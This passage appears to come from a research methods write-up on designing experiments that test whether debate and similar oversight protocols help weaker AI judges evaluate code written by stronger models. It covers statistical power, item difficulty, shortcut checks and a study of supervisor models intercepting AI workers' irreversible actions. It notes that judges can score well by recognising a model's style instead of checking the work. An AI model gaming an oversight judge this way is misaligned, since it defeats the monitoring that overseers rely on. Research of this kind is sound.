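Here n is the number of items per condition, p₀ is the judge's accuracy alone and p₁ is its accuracy with the protocol. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The table applies the formula to a judge with θ = 0 and a protocol with δ = 1, on items with a = 1 and c = 0.5.

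| Difficulty b | Judge alone | With protocol | Items per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 97.6% | 99.1% | 1,200 |
| −1 | 86.6% | 94.0% | 240 |
| 0 | 75.0% | 86.6% | 180 |
| 1 | 63.4% | 75.0% | 250 |
| 2 | 56.0% | 63.4% | 670 |
| 3 | 52.4% | 56.0% | 3,000 |
| 4 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 18,000 |

The most informative items are again those near the judge's own level, where the protocol changes the most verdicts. But oversight is meant for items far above that level, and items at b = 3 need about 17 times as many verdicts as items at b = 0 to provide as much information.

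Comparing two protocols takes even more items. If consultancy adds 0.5 logits and debate adds 1, telling them apart takes about 720 items per condition at b = 0, four times as many as comparing debate with the judge alone.

A judge choosing among four programs, only one of them correct, would have a guessing floor of 25%. With the other values unchanged, the experiment would need about 1,200 items at b = 3 instead of 3,000. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that a success on a problem nobody expected a model to solve is highly informative, but models usually fail such problems, and researchers learn almost nothing from the failures. Wang suggests that tests with fewer and harder questions will have to extract more information from each one. An oversight experiment could, for example, record the judge's confidence or ask it to name an input on which the program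 fails.

### Dividing the budget

Researchers can test the hardest items directly or extrapolate from easier ones. For some simple curves, statisticians have worked out the best way to extrapolate. *Some overview on unbiased interpolation and extrapolation designs* (Broniatowski and Celant, 2014) describes Hoel and Levine's method, which divides a fixed number of measurements among points inside a range to estimate a value outside it. Each point's share is proportional to the weight its measurement carries in the extrapolation. If some points are noisier than others, each share is also proportional to the standard deviation at that point.

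Suppose the researchers want to estimate δ at b = 3 for a judge with θ = 0, with a standard error of half a logit. The true effect is one logit throughout. The table shows how many verdicts per condition they need.

| Method | Verdicts per condition | How to divide them |
|---|---|---|
| Test at b = 3 directly | 2,300 | All at b = 3 |
| Extrapolate, assuming δ changes in a straight line | 940 | 13% at b = −2, 87% at b = 2 |
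| Extrapolate, allowing for a simple curve | 3,400 | 10% at b = −2, 21% at b = 0, 69% at b = 2 |

Extrapolation requires the fewest resources of any method if the effect follows a straight line, and the most if researchers have to allow for a curve. Broniatowski and Celant themselves call knowledge of the curve's form a strong assumption, and researchers test hard items precisely because nobody knows that form.

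Another branch of the theory deals with choosing the measurements that best separate rival formulas. *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models* (2012) describes a criterion by Atkinson and Fedorov. It assumes one formula is true, adjusts the rival's parameters to match that formula as closely as possible, and chooses the points where the remaining disagreement is largest. If the rivals are a constant effect and one that starts to fade at b = 1, much of the budget has to go to items harder than b = 1, but not all of it, because a constant effect can match any single measurement. *Optimal discrimination designs* (2009) warns that designs made this way usually have too few distinct points to estimate all the parameters of the larger formula.

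A third of the problems in the illustrative bank are in the hardest band, where a fading effect would be easiest to distinguish from a constant one, and the rest are spread evenly. This division is a compromise that gives each of the four judges some problems near its own level, though it isn't the best division for any one of them.

### Pairing, clusters and repeated runs

The sample sizes above assume that each condition uses different items. When the same judge reviews the same program with and without debate, the comparison is paired, and differences between programs partly cancel out. If ρ is the correlation between the correctness of the two verdicts, the term in square brackets in the sample-size formula shrinks by 2ρ√[p₀(1 − p₀)p₁(1 − p₁)]. With ρ = 0.5, the requirement at b = 0 falls from 180 items in each condition to about 92 items used in both.

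Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that pairing cut the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard. An oversight experiment that works within bands of difficulty may gain less, because much of the correlation on a leaderboard comes from mixing easy and hard questions. The researchers should estimate the correlation, ρ, from a pilot. The software library *evalci* (2026) can then simulate the power of a test for a given correlation. Kotawala also warns that a common mistake, multiplying the output of some popular sample-size calculators by 1 − ρ, gives only half the number of questions needed (515 instead of 1,028 in one example).

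Clustering, by contrast, increases the required sample size, because a judge's verdicts on the six programs for one problem aren't independent. With m programs per problem and a correlation of r between verdicts on the same problem, the required sample size grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. If r is 0.2, using six programs per problem doubles it.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard error on a reading test, so its 9,622 questions were only about as informative as 1,100 independent ones. Kotawala found that a leaderboard's test was too small to resolve four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten, or six of them once the analysis grouped questions by subject. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in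 typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If they are half their true size, a significance test meant to have a 5% false positive rate will have a rate of about 33%.

These corrections determine what the illustrative bank can detect. Model C contributes 800 programs to the hardest band, two per problem. At r = 0.2, these are equivalent to about 670 independent programs. That is just enough to detect δ = 1 for the strongest judge, which is two logits below that band. Detecting it for the judge at θ = 0 would take 3,000.

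Running each judge several times on the same program might make up the shortfall. Wang distinguishes two sources of noise, the choice of questions and the variation in a model's answers to a given question, and finds that the second is usually larger when researchers compare two models. On a coding test with 164 problems, pairing and averaging together cut the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. On the hardest band, five runs on 800 programs count as 4,000 verdicts if the judge guesses afresh each time, but as only 800 if it always makes the same guess about the same program.

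Setting the judge to always give its most likely answer doesn't remove this noise. Miller shows that it can turn random variation between runs into fixed differences between questions, which repeated runs can't average out. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the smallest variance researchers can reach.

### Checking for shortcuts

A judge can score well without checking the programs. If model A wrote most of the wrong programs and model C wrote most of the correct ones, a judge could succeed by recognizing each model's style.

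Canale and Soulis (2026) faced this problem when they tested live oversight in *ReplayRCA*. AI workers handled refunds, product recalls and stock corrections in a simulated online shop. A supervisor model watched each run and could replace one irreversible action, such as a refund, before it happened. The researchers then restored the shop to that moment, made the replacement and let the worker continue, to see whether the worker now succeeded.

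Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure, and all of those came from three weaker workers. The strongest worker, Qwen 3.8 Flash, produced 18 of the 25 successful ones. A supervisor could therefore have done well by stepping in whenever a run's style looked like a weaker worker's.

A supervisor that did this would also interrupt weak workers that were about to succeed. Canale and Soulis added six more successful runs by weak workers and counted the false alarms. Four or five supervisors watched each run.

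| Successful runs by | Supervised runs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker workers | 59 | 5 (8%) |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 90 | 16 (18%) |

The false alarms were less common on the weak workers' runs, the reverse of what the shortcut would produce. The supervisors' ranking also stayed the same when Canale and Soulis left out all of Qwen's runs. This is good evidence against a crude version of the shortcut, but it rests on only 13 successful runs by weak workers.

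Canale and Soulis acknowledge that they did not test a design in which each worker contributes equal numbers of successes and failures. The code-review bank uses this design, taking one correct and one wrong program from each model on every problem. Getting wrong programs from the strongest model will take many attempts. When Canale and Soulis looked for repeatable failures by Qwen, 210 first attempts yielded three, and none passed their checks for use as a test item.

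*ReplayRCA* also includes a placebo, in which the worker repeats its own original action and then continues. When Canale and Soulis replayed runs this way from random steps, the worker succeeded 28% of the time with no correction. Without the placebo, a useless supervisor would have got credit for those recoveries.

A debate experiment needs a similar control, because a long transcript might change a judge's behavior regardless of its content. Researchers could show some judges a debate about a different program for the same problem. Guo and colleagues used a simpler control, an empty section in the same format as the evidence, to confirm that the content caused the improvement.

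Some further checks need no new transcripts. A judge given the program without the problem should do little better than 50%, and so should a simple classifier given only the program's length and number of comments. If either does much better, the correct and wrong programs differ in some superficial way. The researchers should also search every prompt for fragments of the hidden tests.

### Problems on which scale doesn't help

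Models solve more programming problems every year, so the strongest judge may soon solve even the hardest band of a bank like this one without help. This is partly why UK AISI calls for realistic datasets on which larger models do no better, or do worse. It also asks for a benchmark of research advice whose scores are unrelated to general progress from more computing power and training on checkable tasks. If a protocol helps on such items, the judge's general improvement is unlikely to explain the gain.

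Guo and colleagues may have found a small dataset of this kind by accident. They gave six reviewers, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter model to GPT-4.1, organized but unchecked evidence about 122 patches. The best reviewer rejected defective patches only 10 percentage points more often than acceptable ones, and the worst rejected defective patches slightly less often than acceptable ones. Larger models did not do consistently better. When the reviewers also saw the official test results, the difference rose to at least 87 points for five of the six. So the patches could be judged, and better evidence helped much more than a larger reviewer did. However, only 32 of the patches were acceptable, so each of these differences has a margin of error of up to about 20 points. Much stronger models also now exist.

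Items with wrong answer keys also show flat scaling, so experts need to check every flat item a search finds. Items that no current model can solve look flat too, until a new model solves them.

In item response theory, a flat item has near-zero discrimination with respect to general ability, so it can't help place judges on the scale. The researchers should keep such items in a separate set, run all three conditions on them, and compare the protocol's effect on them with its effect on ordinary items where the judge alone is equally accurate.

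### People or models as judges?

The design needs more than 100,000 model calls to produce its transcripts and verdicts, not counting calibration. Using models as judges makes an experiment of this size possible. *ReplayRCA*, a project by two authors, used about 66,000 calls and 960 million tokens (pieces of text that models read or write) in total.

The students in Wen and colleagues' study had ten minutes to judge each program. At that rate, 86,400 verdicts would take 14,400 hours. Comparing debate with an unaided judge would take about 60 hours on items at the judge's level and 1,000 hours on items three logits harder, not counting time to read the debates. People remember programs, so each person can review a given problem only once, with the condition assigned at random. The analysis has to treat each person's verdicts as a cluster.

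*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) offers a rule for replacing people with models in surveys. Researchers compare human and model responses on a calibration sample, estimate the model's bias and extra variability, and collect more model responses to compensate. In one example, where the bias is a tenth of the effect under study, 270 model responses replace 175 people in each condition. Across four conditions, the 1,080 model responses still cost far less than recruiting 700 people.

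The rule divides the sample size by (1 − |bias/effect|)², so the required sample grows without limit as the bias approaches the size of the effect. A bias that large could easily occur with oversight protocols. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate made people more accurate and a small model less accurate, so the error from using the model to estimate the effect on people was larger than the effect itself, and collecting more verdicts from the model would not have corrected it.

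A sensible compromise is to run the full design with model judges and a small part of it with people. Testing people on about 180 programs per condition, at a difficulty where people on their own are right 75% of the time, would show whether debate adds roughly the same δ for them as for models. If it doesn't, the forecast applies only to AI judges.

### Fit the rivals, test once and publish

The researchers fit several formulas to the verdicts on models A and B in the eight easier bands. In one formula δ is constant, while in others it changes steadily with difficulty, fades beyond some threshold, or depends on the judge's ability. Each formula also has a version with separate curves for correct and wrong programs, to catch protocols that only make a judge more lenient. The researchers then use each formula to forecast the verdicts for model C on the easier problems, for A and B on the hardest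 ones, and for C on the hardest ones. They look at the verdicts they set aside only after making these forecasts, as in a backtest.

The constant-effect formula predicts that the strongest judge will be 63% accurate with debate on model C's hardest programs. If the formula holds, the observed accuracy should fall between about 58% and 68%, allowing for uncertainty in the fit and in the test. If debate has stopped working, the expected accuracy is 56%, and the result will fall below that range about nine times in ten. If debate's effect has only halved, the result will fall below the range about one time in three, so the experiment would usually fail to detect the change.

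A more flexible formula is harder to refute. If δ is allowed to change steadily with difficulty, the forecast range widens to about 55–72%. That includes the 56% expected if debate has no effect, so the forecast could hardly fail.

The design is weakest at extrapolating to stronger overseen models. The fit includes only A and B, and a straight line always fits two effects perfectly, so the data cannot show that the line is wrong. If C is as far above B in strength as B is above A, extending the line to C gives a forecast with ten times the variance of one that assumes δ is the same for all three. Researchers with money to spare should add overseen models before they add problems.

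Finally, they publish a table with one row per verdict. Each row lists the judge and its version, the problem, the program and its author, the condition, the wording of the instructions, the run, the verdict and the ground truth. Wang recommends releasing results for each question, ideally from several runs, so that other researchers can measure every kind of noise. They could also fit formulas the original researchers hadn't thought of. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* comes with its prompts, the stored outputs of every round, and checksums for confirming that the files are unchanged. Guo and colleagues could score only 121 of their 122 final cases in one analysis, because they had stored a file in a temporary folder that was no longer available.

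Publishing the problems would let them leak into training data. The researchers can release the verdicts immediately under coded labels and hold back the text of the problems in the hardest band, so that they can give them to stronger models later.
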